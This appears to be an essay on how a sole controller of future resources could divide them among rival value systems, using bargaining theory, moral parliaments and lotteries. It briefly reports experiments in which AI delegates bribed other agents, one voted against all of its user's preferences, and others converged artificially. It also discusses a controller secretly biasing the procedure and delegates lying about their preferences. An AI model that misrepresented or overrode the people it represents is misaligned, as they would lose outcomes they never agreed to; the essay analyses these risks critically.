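Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call this solution the "coco" value, usually written CoCo, because it combines a cooperative part and a competitive part. In their example, two hot-dog vendors serve a town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same spot, they split its customers equally. Without cooperation, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings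 are highest, at $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. The cooperative part gives each vendor half of that total, $340. The competitive part then moves $100 from the second vendor to the first, which is half of the first vendor's $200 lead when both choose the beach. The first vendor ends up with $440 and the second with $240. They can reach this split by going to separate spots and having the first pay the second $160.

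The solution requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players. Growth and Shrine nearly meet these conditions, because both are linear and units can serve as money between them. The choice of theory hardly matters in such cases, because all the major two-person solutions with variable threats coincide when players can pay each other, as Kalai and Kalai (2013) show in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*.

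A threat is worth less if carrying it out would also hurt whoever makes it. If Shrine would lose 30 units by carrying out its threat, the gap between the fallbacks shrinks from 50 to 20 and Shrine gets 59.5 units. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to many players and apply it to "spoilers", such as a municipal employee who can hold up building permits. If the output of a very large group depends on one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 per cent of that output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent. If a single regulator faced an expected punishment equal to half of the lost output for withholding approval, the position would be worth only about 6 per cent. By the same reasoning, a minor power that could block everyone else's expansion into space with little harm to itself might claim a quarter of the resources.

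Nash knew that his model needed something to hold players to their threats, since carrying out a threat may bring a player no benefit. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) quotes him on the need for "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where the same players keep dealing with each other, and finds enforcement much less of a problem there. A realistic simulation of rival powers would therefore probably include some threats.

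### Threat-resistant bargaining

Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. A player who acquires a weapon that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500.

Appel traces the problem to one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, which requires that an extra option never reduce a player's share. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so being able to steer reduces the driver's share. Similarly, people might pay someone who was unavoidably about to harm them, but this is no reason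 to pay someone who could choose not to.

Appel's first remedy is to change the fallback so that each side's action is its best response to what the other would do if talks failed. Appel prefers a version called a correlated equilibrium, in which the sides can coordinate through a shared random signal and neither would gain by departing from the plan alone. Shrine's threat would fail this test if carrying it out used up even a few units that could have become monuments. A threat that used up none of these units could still pass, because Shrine would be indifferent between carrying it out and not.

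Appel calls this solution fairly unsatisfying. There are usually many correlated equilibria, some better for one side than the other, with no agreed way to choose among them. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a group could achieve alone, because that depends on whether everyone else would unite, fight or form groups of their own. It also matters for a controller that the test excludes harm only if a party would inflict it solely to gain leverage. A person who wants as much suffering as possible would cause it without expecting concessions in return, so the test would not exclude that harm.

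Appel later proposed a different method, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"). In the simplest case, Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him, but another would earn the two of them more in total. Alice pays him just enough to take the second action, so he ends up with $41.01 and she keeps the rest of the gain. If Bob then brings a gun that he would not otherwise want to fire, she pays him no more. Appel proved that this is the only solution for the simple case that satisfies five conditions, including resistance to such threats. When both sides can act, each has an equal chance of going first. The side that goes first assumes that the other will do what is best for itself, and pays it the minimum needed to cooperate. The other side takes whatever gain is left. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders.

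For the 99 units, this approach separates what the parties could get for themselves from what they could do to each other. A party's fallback matters only because it limits how much the other side can demand before that party walks away. With fallbacks of 10 and 40, Growth can demand at most 59 units and Shrine at most 89. Averaging each side's best and worst results gives Growth 34.5 and Shrine 64.5, the same as Nash's formula. With Shrine's costless threat, each side can demand all 99 units, because no division could leave Growth with less than zero. The average is then 49.5 each, and Shrine gains nothing from the threat.

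The ROSE value is weaker against conditional threats, in which a party spoils all of its rival's options except surrender. Such threats still benefit the threatener, although the benefit depends on what it stands to gain rather than on how much harm it could do. If both sides became expert at such threats, the result would approach a coin toss over who wins outright. Appel later reported a candidate solution that provably avoids this problem, but much work remains. When parties can't pay each other, one bargain may also have several ROSE points, and Appel hasn't proved that every game has at least one. A controller could use the ROSE value for Growth and Shrine, but it doesn't yet have a complete method for bargaining among many parties.

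### Leaving threats out

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about threats mainly because someone might carry them out. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

On many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that could make up for them. Using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. For example, if resources used to create misery do a hundred times as much harm as the same resources would do good by supporting flourishing lives, using 1% of resources for misery outweighs the good from using the other 99% for flourishing. If carrying out threats used a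 large share of resources, most value could be lost even on views that weigh good and bad equally.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. They haven't studied the subject closely, and there is little public work on it, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

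A sole controller has an advantage here over a world of many powers because it can refuse to enforce threats. Its simulated negotiators have no weapons, and it is the umpire that Nash's theory requires. It could set a floor so that no party's fallback is worse than if the resources lay idle. Growth's fallback would then rise from −50 to 0, and each side would get 49.5 units. The controller wouldn't need to decide which actions count as threats, and the floor would also protect Growth from people who sincerely want misery.

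The floor is less effective if the fallback reflects a balance of power. Suppose Shrine could threaten to destroy the 10 units that Growth would have held. Growth's fallback then falls from 10 units to 0, which the floor allows, and its final share falls from 34.5 units to 29.5. A controller that bases the fallback on a world of rival powers has to decide which of their weapons to leave out, but it can ignore weapons if it starts from nothing or from equal shares. Whichever fallback it uses, the recipients may still threaten each other after the division.

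### Imitating a world of many powers

A controller might still try to reproduce what many powers would have agreed on. This would reward past strength, however people acquired it, and a faithful imitation would also reward readiness to threaten. Most of the loss would fall on weak groups with linear views, since a satiable view such as Home takes so little to satisfy.

People who expected this method would also try to improve their fallbacks beforehand. If Growth could use up 2 units to raise its fallback by 10, it would gain 5 units in the bargain. Shrine would have the same incentive, and if both did it, the changes would cancel out and leave only 95 units to divide. They would even turn down deals that benefited both of them. Suppose that before the bargain, Growth could accept a deal that raised its own fallback from 10 to 15 units and Shrine's from 40 to 55. Growth would refuse, because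 its final share would fall from 34.5 to 29.5.

The controller would also have to guess how a history that never happened would have turned out. Power shifts over time, so the result might depend heavily on whether the simulation starts a day or a decade before the controller took over. If the controller sets the fallbacks at 25 and 25 instead of 10 and 40, Growth gains 15 units. Nobody could test the estimate by experiment, so a controller that favoured Growth could easily hide that preference in the simulation.

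One argument for imitation is restitution. If someone seized control of the world, people who had held land, wealth or votes might reasonably ask for what they would otherwise have had. The argument is stronger for votes and honest earnings than for armies, and it supports no claim to gains from threats.

A more practical argument is that agreements that reflect each party's power may be easier to accept and keep. A commenter on Appel's post suggests that the fallback should reflect what happens when bargaining breaks down, because each party then has good reason to prefer the agreement. The commenter adds that this outcome is hard to measure, since nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid, and proposes using evidence from negotiations that failed.

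This argument applies only to power that people actually have. If the controller is secure, a party that would have been strong in some other history can't break the agreement. But the controller may need powerful people's cooperation before it takes control, or expect its control to weaken later, especially in distant galaxies. In either case, it has to offer each of them at least what they could get by refusing. Full imitation requires much more than this. If Shrine could secure 40 units by itself, it has reason to accept an equal split of 49.5 each. If Shrine could secure 60 and Growth 10, the controller could give Shrine just over 60 and leave Growth with almost 39, whereas full imitation would give Growth only 24.5.

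## Moral parliaments

A controller that simulates a bargain has to choose the fallback point itself, unless it uses a moral parliament, which supplies one. In this imagined assembly, delegates representing different value systems bargain and then vote, knowing that the vote will settle anything they fail to agree on.

### From one person's doubts to many people's values

The moral parliament began as advice for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that each theory send delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support and vote, and the person acts on the result. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would decide most issues, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on those to win the issue they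 care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor that left much open.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the idea of a moral parliament more fully. In its main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that vertebrates such as pigs matter too, 10 per cent that all animals matter, including clams, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows the theory she has most credence in, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being so. Newberry and Ord expect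 her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

Bostrom saw that a theory with just over half of the delegates would have all the power. To prevent this, he imagines that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. The largest party then makes concessions to avoid a lottery that never takes place. Newberry and Ord keep this device and suggest that a similar stipulation could deal with delegates who lie about their preferences. But they concede that members of a real parliament would see through the device, at least over time. A sole controller could therefore not rely on it, because its delegates would represent people's values instead of one person's doubts.

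These stipulations are harmless when one person imagines the parliament, because deceiving an imaginary delegate wrongs nobody. But suppose that Growth had 90 delegates and Shrine had 10, and that Growth's delegates gave up resources because they feared a lottery that the controller never intended to hold. Growth's real adherents could fairly complain that they had lost galaxies because of the deception. A controller that represents real people should therefore be ready to hold any lottery it announces.

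### Seats, motions, bargaining and votes

The controller first decides how many delegates each value system gets, using any of the methods it could use to weight value systems. For example, one delegate per person gives Home 90 delegates, Growth 6 and Shrine 4. Newberry and Ord point out that splitting a theory into variants makes no difference if delegates vote as individuals.

Next, the controller decides what options the delegates can vote on and how much each vote covers. Newberry and Ord leave this largely to common sense and would convene the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. A controller could put the whole division to one vote or hold a separate vote on every galaxy.

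The delegates then bargain. They can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Finally, they vote. The voting rule affects the bargaining as well as the result, because it determines what each group can expect if talks fail.

### Majority rule and proportional chances

Under majority rule, Home's 90 delegates decide every vote. They can give Home the 1 unit it wants, and the other groups then have nothing to offer them for the remaining 99. Home's delegates could still trade those units or give them away. If they leave after the first vote instead, the units go unused. If they allow a second vote but abstain, Growth's 6 delegates outvote Shrine's 4 and take all 99.

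Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In a parliament of 100, four delegates who vote together have a 4 per cent chance of winning, so others have a reason to bargain with them. This resembles a random dictator lottery, but Newberry and Ord think that name is misleading, because the delegates bargain first and the winning vote may be for a compromise.

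In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) argue more generally for using chance. They note that under majority rule, even a faction with 49 per cent of the votes may never influence a decision. They imagine three factions, two of which like a compromise almost as much as their own favourites. They argue that any rule without randomness that lets those two factions give the compromise some chance of winning also lets them make the third faction's votes irrelevant.

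Their own method, MaxParC, lets voters bargain through their ratings. A voter who rates an option at 13 approves of it if fewer than 13 per cent of voters don't. After working out who approves of what, MaxParC draws one ballot at random and, from the options approved on that ballot, picks the one with the most approval overall. If everyone gives a single compromise a positive rating, it is certain to win. This would reduce the negotiation needed among the three views, but it wouldn't determine which of many acceptable compromises to choose.

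Heitzig and Simmons also simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and measured satisfaction on a scale from 0 per cent for a voter's least preferred option to 100 per cent for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67 per cent under four common methods (including plurality voting), 61 per cent under MaxParC and 57 per cent when a randomly drawn ballot decided. Proportional power therefore lowered average satisfaction, but the drop was small compared with the inequality under majoritarian methods. In over three-quarters of cases, the gap between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting, in which the highest total score wins, was at least seven times the average loss from switching to MaxParC.

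These results apply less well to a sole controller. Heitzig and Simmons recommend such methods mainly for everyday decisions, because good and bad luck even out over many votes. A controller may divide the universe only once, so it matters much more that the delegates reach a deal before the draw.

### The deal in the three-view case

Suppose the parliament votes once, by proportional chances voting, on who gets all 100 units. If each group votes for itself, Home has a 90 per cent chance of winning, Growth 6 per cent and Shrine 4 per cent. The winner scores 1 and the others score 0, so the expected scores are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. These are the fallback scores if talks fail.

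Home's adherents face a 10 per cent risk of losing their good life on Earth. They can remove it only if everyone votes for a motion that gives Home what it needs, so Home's delegates accept 1 unit for certain and leave the other 99 to Growth and Shrine. If the three views have equal weight in Nash's bargaining formula, Growth gets 50.5 units and Shrine 48.5, as in the earlier calculation with a lottery as the fallback. If each delegate has equal weight instead, Growth and Shrine split the 89 units they gain from the agreement six to four, and end up with 59.4 and 39.6 units.

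| Voting rule and outcome | Home | Growth | Shrine | Average over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, Home ignores the other 99 units | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Majority rule, Home abstains on the other 99 units | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.663 |
| Proportional chances, no deal (expected scores) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.333 |
| Proportional chances, views bargain as equals | 1 | 0.505 | 0.485 | 0.663 |
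| Proportional chances, delegates bargain as equals | 1 | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.663 |

Without a deal, proportional chances voting does no better on average than a ruler who imposes one view. The gain comes from bargaining, and it depends on Home's adherents caring about a 10 per cent risk of losing the vote. If they had 9,990 delegates out of 10,000, that risk would be only 0.1 per cent, and they might not bother to negotiate.

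### Trades across possible universes

Delegates can also trade influence in one possible state of the world for influence in another. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, described the puzzle this creates and returned to it in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. In his example, Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist who prefers benefits sooner. Both think the universe is equally likely to support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or an incomparably larger number. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller one, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger one. Tom accepts these lopsided terms because, by his standards, extra resources would do far more good in the larger universe.

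Delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals. Those who want to fill the cosmos with happy lives would give up votes in small universes to gain votes in large ones. According to Dai, the best current estimate is that we live in a small universe, so after these deals, delegates who care little about the cosmos would control the parliament. But Dai still seemed to care about the cosmos and had never made such a deal. The puzzle is whether a person in this position should act as if their delegates had made one.

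If delegates can't trade in this way, the parliament may choose one policy when every delegate thinks another is better. If they can, its decisions may depend on beliefs about physics that people no longer hold.

One proposed solution is to honour only the deals that delegates would have made if they had known what they know now. Tom would then owe Eve nothing, because he would never have offered her $1 million for a promise about a universe he knew didn't exist. This resolves the puzzle but removes much of the benefit of trading under uncertainty. Eve has little reason to promise Tom anything if he can cancel his side of the deal when he loses.

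If a controller represents real people, it matters whether they actually agreed to a deal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that the argument for following hypothetical deals may not convince a total utilitarian. Growth's adherents could add that nobody asked them. They would have a much weaker complaint if they had authorised their delegates to take such risks and then lost. A controller could therefore enforce only the deals that delegates actually made, not those they might have made earlier. It may have to settle the division before it knows how much of space is usable, so it could also ask delegates to agree in advance on what to do after each possible discovery.

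### Software parliaments

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, released in 2024 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets donors try different parliamentary rules on charitable giving. Each worldview has scores from 0 to 1 for the importance it places on things such as shrimp, future people, justice and avoiding risk. Each project has a scale, a chance of success and a profile of whom it benefits and how. The software combines these to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project. The user then decides how many delegates each worldview gets and picks a method for dividing the money.

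Rethink Priorities modeled one parliament on the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. With the same delegates and projects, the methods gave very different results.

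| Method | How it chooses | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most credence | Preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Maximises average support, weighted by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Looks for options that many worldviews rank highly | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Looks for options that many worldviews find acceptable | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
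| Nash bargaining | Lets worldviews bargain over their shares of the budget | The widest mix of causes |

The results also depended on factual assumptions. When Rethink Priorities multiplied by ten the assumed scale of a project to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, the project became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. The team found it hard to agree on the numbers, even for a teaching tool. They also warned that some worldviews may not fit this format, such as those based more on whether an act is permissible than on how much value it produces.

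The tool's delegates are sets of numbers, and they don't talk to each other. In some later projects, AI systems play the delegates. The *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* has six, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy. The project uses them to draft constitutions for a superintelligent AI, and varies one delegate's voting weight from 0 to 90 per cent to see how the text changes.

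Other experiments used AI delegates to represent real people. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 class at Stanford in which thirty students each trained an AI agent to vote as they would on shareholder proposals. On ten test proposals, the agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Two agents matched on all ten.

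The agents then received 100 tokens each to buy and sell votes on three divisive proposals. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, which is the kind of trade Bostrom had in mind. But many agents bribed others who were already voting their way, and one voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. The agents knew how their students would vote but had learned little about what the students would give up to win. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game. In an earlier experiment, agents who could write their own constitution expanded it from under 200 words to almost 10,000 in twelve sessions, and spent most of their debates on procedure.

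AI delegates may also agree too readily. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, assigned seven AI evaluators value perspectives such as security, simplicity and risk-taking, and asked them to rank policy options after a debate. When one small model played all seven, their first choices clustered heavily on one option. Using a different model for each evaluator reduced a measure of this clustering from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent for a child welfare policy, and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent for a housing policy. Giving more weight to evaluators whose reasoning matched their assigned values reduced the clustering further for child welfare, but not for housing.

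*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on more varied models, were just as similar. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one.

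A controller would have more capable models than these experiments used, and better models may represent people more accurately. But a sole controller might well run every delegate on its own best system, and Sela found the most artificial agreement when all the delegates shared a model. In the three-view case, Shrine's delegates could then accept settlements without monuments because the model tends to favor Growth's arguments. Shrine's adherents would lose their share without having changed their minds. Interviewing people on the specific question would help, as would letting them approve or reject what their delegates have accepted.

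### Agenda control

Majority preferences can form a cycle, which gives power to whoever decides the order of votes. In Newberry and Ord's example, three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the chair first puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If the chair starts with B against C, A wins. If delegates vote sincerely, the option that the chair saves for last always wins.

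Proportional chances voting prevents this trick when all three options are on one ballot, since each then has a one-third chance. But the chair still decides which options appear. Suppose a controller that secretly favours Growth allows only two motions. The first gives 1 unit to Home and 99 to Growth, and the second gives everything to Shrine. Home's delegates will vote for the first, which then has a 96 per cent chance of winning, and the controller can say that it only held a vote.

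Holding more votes, each on a smaller share of the resources, also gives Home less reason to make a deal. If the parliament votes separately on two regions of 50 units, Home has a 99 per cent chance of winning at least one. If it votes separately on each of the 100 units, Home is almost certain to get what it needs. If all delegates then keep voting for their own view, Home can expect 90 units, Growth 6 and Shrine 4, the same as under equal shares per person. Separate votes, like separate bargains, also make it harder for groups to trade one region for another.

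One safeguard is to let delegates write the motions. Low and colleagues expected this to cause trouble on their site, because an agent writing to win votes might represent its user less well. They compared methods over ten deliberations, using two AI judges to decide which statement better reflected each agent's position. The judges preferred the site's winning statement to one that a single model wrote from all the opinions in 62 and 93 per cent of clear-cut comparisons. When a central model wrote the candidates and the agents only ranked them, these figures fell to 24 and 36 per cent. The sample is small, but the results give a controller some reason not to write all the motions itself.

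### Posing as an extremist

Delegates can gain by pretending that a compromise is worse for them than it is. In the earlier example of inhabited monuments, each unit is worth 0.8 of a unit to both Growth and Shrine, and honest bargaining gives each a score of 0.792. If Shrine's delegates falsely claim that residents defile a shrine, so that each unit is worth only 0.4 to them, Nash's formula puts about 83 units into inhabited monuments and 16 into ordinary ones. Shrine's true score rises to 0.82, while Growth's falls to 0.66.

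Shrine's delegates can also exaggerate too much. If they claim a value below 0.2, the formula allocates nothing to inhabited monuments. Shrine then gets 48.5 units of ordinary monuments, far less than it would have gained by telling the truth. Exaggerating is therefore risky for a delegate who doesn't know exactly how much the other side values a compromise.

How much influence delegates gain from extreme claims also depends on the voting method. Rethink Priorities considers delegates who put enormous value on saving lives and may refuse to trade a life for any amount of income. They have very little influence if the parliament uses the median valuation, but could have much more under approval voting, expected choiceworthiness or minimax, a rule that makes the worst outcome for any delegate as good as possible.

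### Blocs

The division of 50.5 and 48.5 units assumes all three views negotiate together, but two of them may do better by making a deal first. Suppose Home and Growth agree to back a motion that gives Home 1 unit and Growth 99. That motion has a 96 per cent chance of winning, so Home's expected score rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and Growth's from 0.06 to 0.95. Shrine's stays at 0.04.

Home would still like to remove the remaining 4 per cent risk. The bloc can offer Shrine slightly more than 4 units for its votes, leaving Growth with almost 95. Shrine has reason to accept, because the offer is better than its chance in the lottery. If Home had joined Shrine first, Shrine would have ended up with almost 93 units and Growth with slightly more than 6. Home doesn't care what happens to distant galaxies, yet its choice of partner would decide who gets nearly all of them. Growth and Shrine would compete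 for its support by offering whatever else Home's delegates might want, including personal favours.

A controller can avoid this by simulating only negotiations that include everyone, but that makes the procedure less like a parliament. The controller would also need to decide whether views or delegates bargain as equals. If views bargain as equals, Growth can again gain by registering as two views, even though its six delegates would still have only six votes.

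### Parliament or formula

If the delegates always reach a deal that includes everyone, the vote matters only because it determines what would happen without a deal. A controller could then skip the simulated debate and calculate the same division with Nash's bargaining formula, using a random dictator lottery as the fallback.

Newberry and Ord argue for a parliament mainly by comparing it with maximising expected choiceworthiness. They say a parliament finds compromises more readily and prevents a theory from gaining power just because it treats the stakes as enormous. Nash's formula has much the same advantages, so these arguments give a controller little reason to prefer a parliament to a computed bargain.

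Delegates in a parliament can invent options, whereas the formula only selects from those that someone has listed. Unlike the formula, delegates can also represent views that don't assign a value to every outcome, such as Kira's ban on pork. A delegate for that view can refuse one option and negotiate over the rest without saying how many units of resources a broken rule is worth.

The drawback of this approach is that it is vague. Newberry and Ord can't derive Kira's curry from their rules and say only that it seems the most plausible result. They acknowledge that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also show that several rival approaches amount to parliaments with different procedures. For example, following your favourite theory is like giving the largest party absolute power.

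The unspecified details of a moral parliament matter little when someone uses it for a small personal choice, but a controller could use every one of them to favour its own values. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a simulated debate was fair, especially if another run might end differently. It therefore seems better to use the parliament to find options and the formula to choose among them. Delegates might suggest inhabited monuments, for instance. The controller could then publish the options, each view's scores and the fallback, so that anyone could check the division.

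## Lotteries

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, delegates face a draw only if they fail to agree. A controller could also divide the resources themselves by lottery. It could hold one draw for everything, a separate draw for each region of space, or a draw only for what the parties can't settle by bargaining.

### One draw for everything

In a random dictator lottery, the controller gives each entrant a chance of winning, draws one and uses all the resources as the winner wishes. The entrants can be people or value systems, usually with equal odds. In the three-view case, a draw among people gives the same expected scores as a parliament that reaches no deal: 0.90 for Home, 0.06 for Growth and 0.04 for Shrine. A draw among views gives each view an expected score of 0.33.

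Under both draws, the three views' expected scores average one third, the same as under rule by a single view. The winner scores 1 and the other two score 0, so changing the odds only moves expected score from one view to another.

Because Growth is linear, a 6 per cent chance of everything and a guaranteed 6 units are both worth 0.06 to it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a similar equivalence for people who must share one AI model and have linear preferences. Choosing one person by lottery and deploying that person's ideal model has the same expected effect as deploying a model set at the weighted average of everyone's ideals.

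A satiable view does far worse from the draw. Home scores 1 with a guaranteed 6 units, but a 6 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.06 to it. In a draw among people, Home has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but this is still worse than equal shares per person, which guarantee its adherents all they want.

Some people who want ever more monuments may still dislike risk. Suppose a Shrine adherent would rather have 4 units for certain than a 4 per cent chance of 100. The scale measures value by the gambles people would accept, so this adherent's view is not linear, and a draw would also leave them worse off.

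A draw is easy for the controller to run because it doesn't require comparing how much different views value anything. Entrants also have nothing to gain by lying about what they want, which is true of few other rules. A lie makes no difference unless the liar wins, and then the liar misses out on their favourite outcome. Entrants can still gain by entering more than once, by copying themselves in a draw among people or splitting their doctrine in a draw among views.

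The controller also has to decide what happens to resources the winner doesn't want. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the value of a random dictator lottery is well defined only if each party has a single favourite outcome. Home's adherents have many, since they don't care what happens to the other 99 units. Suppose the controller responds to a Home win by holding a second draw among the ten remaining people for those 99 units. Growth's expected score rises to 0.59 and Shrine's to 0.40, and the average over views reaches 0.63. Home still faces a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

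### Separate draws for each region

The controller could divide space into regions and repeat the draw for each, with the same entrants and odds. A draw among people for each of the 100 units almost removes Home's risk of winning nothing, as separate votes in a parliament do. In draws among views, that risk is 1.7 per cent with ten regions and negligible with a hundred.

Growth's expected score in the draws among people is still 0.06, but its result varies much less. It usually wins 4 to 8 units, and its chance of winning none is 0.2 per cent, compared with 94 per cent in a single draw. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) defends random dictatorship partly on the ground that everyone gets a turn in the long run if a group repeats it. Drawing for many regions works much like taking many turns, so the results come close to equal shares and waste about as much.

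Separate draws protect Home only if all units are alike. If its adherents need the region that contains the Earth, winning other regions doesn't help them. They have a 90 per cent chance of keeping that region in a draw among people and a 33 per cent chance in a draw among views, however many other draws the controller holds. To protect them, the controller would have to guarantee them that region before drawing for the rest.

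### Projects with a minimum size

Suppose Shrine's faith calls for a single monument that needs at least 60 units. Shrine scores 0 with fewer units than that, and 0.01 per unit, as before, with 60 or more. An equal share of 33.3 units is now worth nothing to Shrine, while a one-in-three chance of everything is worth 0.33. Growth scores 0.33 either way.

Dividing the draw into smaller ones removes this advantage. With ten regions of 10 units each, Shrine has about an 8 per cent chance of winning the six it needs. With a hundred regions, its chance of winning 60 is about one in 20 million. Many small draws protect Home but leave Shrine almost no chance, while one large draw gives Shrine a better chance but puts Home at risk, so a controller that cares about both views can't use the same kind of draw for everything.

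### A draw for what bargaining leaves open

If the parties bargain first, only those still in dispute need to enter the draw, with odds that match their bargaining weights. Home would agree to take its 1 unit and stay out of the draw. Growth and Shrine could then draw for the other 99 units, at 60–40 odds if people count equally or at even odds if views count equally. The table compares this procedure with the others, using the original Shrine view, which has no minimum size.

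| Procedure | Home | Growth | Shrine | Average over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw among people | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.333 |
| One draw among views | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| 100 separate draws among people | almost 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.367 |
| 100 separate draws among views | almost 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.556 |
| 1 unit to Home, then a 60–40 draw | 1 | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.663 |
| 1 unit to Home, then an even draw | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.663 |

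The last two rows match the Nash bargains without a draw, because Growth and Shrine are both linear. A draw becomes useful when the parties want something they can't share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that Nash's formula itself selects a lottery when two theories favour opposite options, no third option exists, and the fallback is the worst outcome for each. Each theory's chance of winning equals its weight. For example, if Growth and Shrine wanted the same star and neither had any use for half of it, the formula would select a draw for it.

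A draw is also the better option in the case of the 60-unit monument. Without one, the best agreement for Shrine and Growth gives them 60 and 39 units, with a product of 0.60 × 0.39 = 0.234. A coin toss for all 99 units gives each an expected score of 0.495, which raises the product to 0.245. A better-designed draw has the same expected scores with less risk. It gives an 82.5 per cent chance that Shrine gets 60 units and Growth 39, and a 17.5 per cent chance that Growth gets all 99. Growth therefore always gets at least 39 units.

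### Equal chances and fairness

Philosophers have mostly defended lotteries as a fair way to allocate things that people can't share. Much of this work starts from John Broome's essay "Fairness" (1990). Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that Broome uses the word "claim" for a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. In Broome's account, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but wasteful. Tossing a coin is partly fair, because both people get the same chance but only one gets the medicine. Giving it to one of them without a coin toss is the least fair of the three options.

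This theory gives a controller little reason to hold a draw for resources it can divide. Equal shares give people with equal claims the same amount, while a draw gives them only the same chance. Some authors reply that a lottery also divides the good, by splitting it into equal chances. Piller calls this a division in name only, since one person still ends up with the whole good. The argument from fairness is therefore strongest for goods like the 60-unit monument, which would lose most of their value if divided.

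Equal chances may still matter when the alternative is picking a winner outright. If two outcomes are equally good, standard utility theory ranks a coin toss between them no higher than either one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this conflicts with people's sense of fairness, and Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, also argues that a utilitarian approach can't account for the fairness of random selection. The average over views has the same limitation, since it is one third for both a fair draw and a coup.

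When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. He sees nothing unfair in simply giving it to the first person, and thinks it would be wrong to give the second even a 1 in 1,000 chance. Piller agrees about cases like this but finds a weighted lottery reasonable when the claims are nearly equal. He argues that Broome's theory, properly understood, implies the same.

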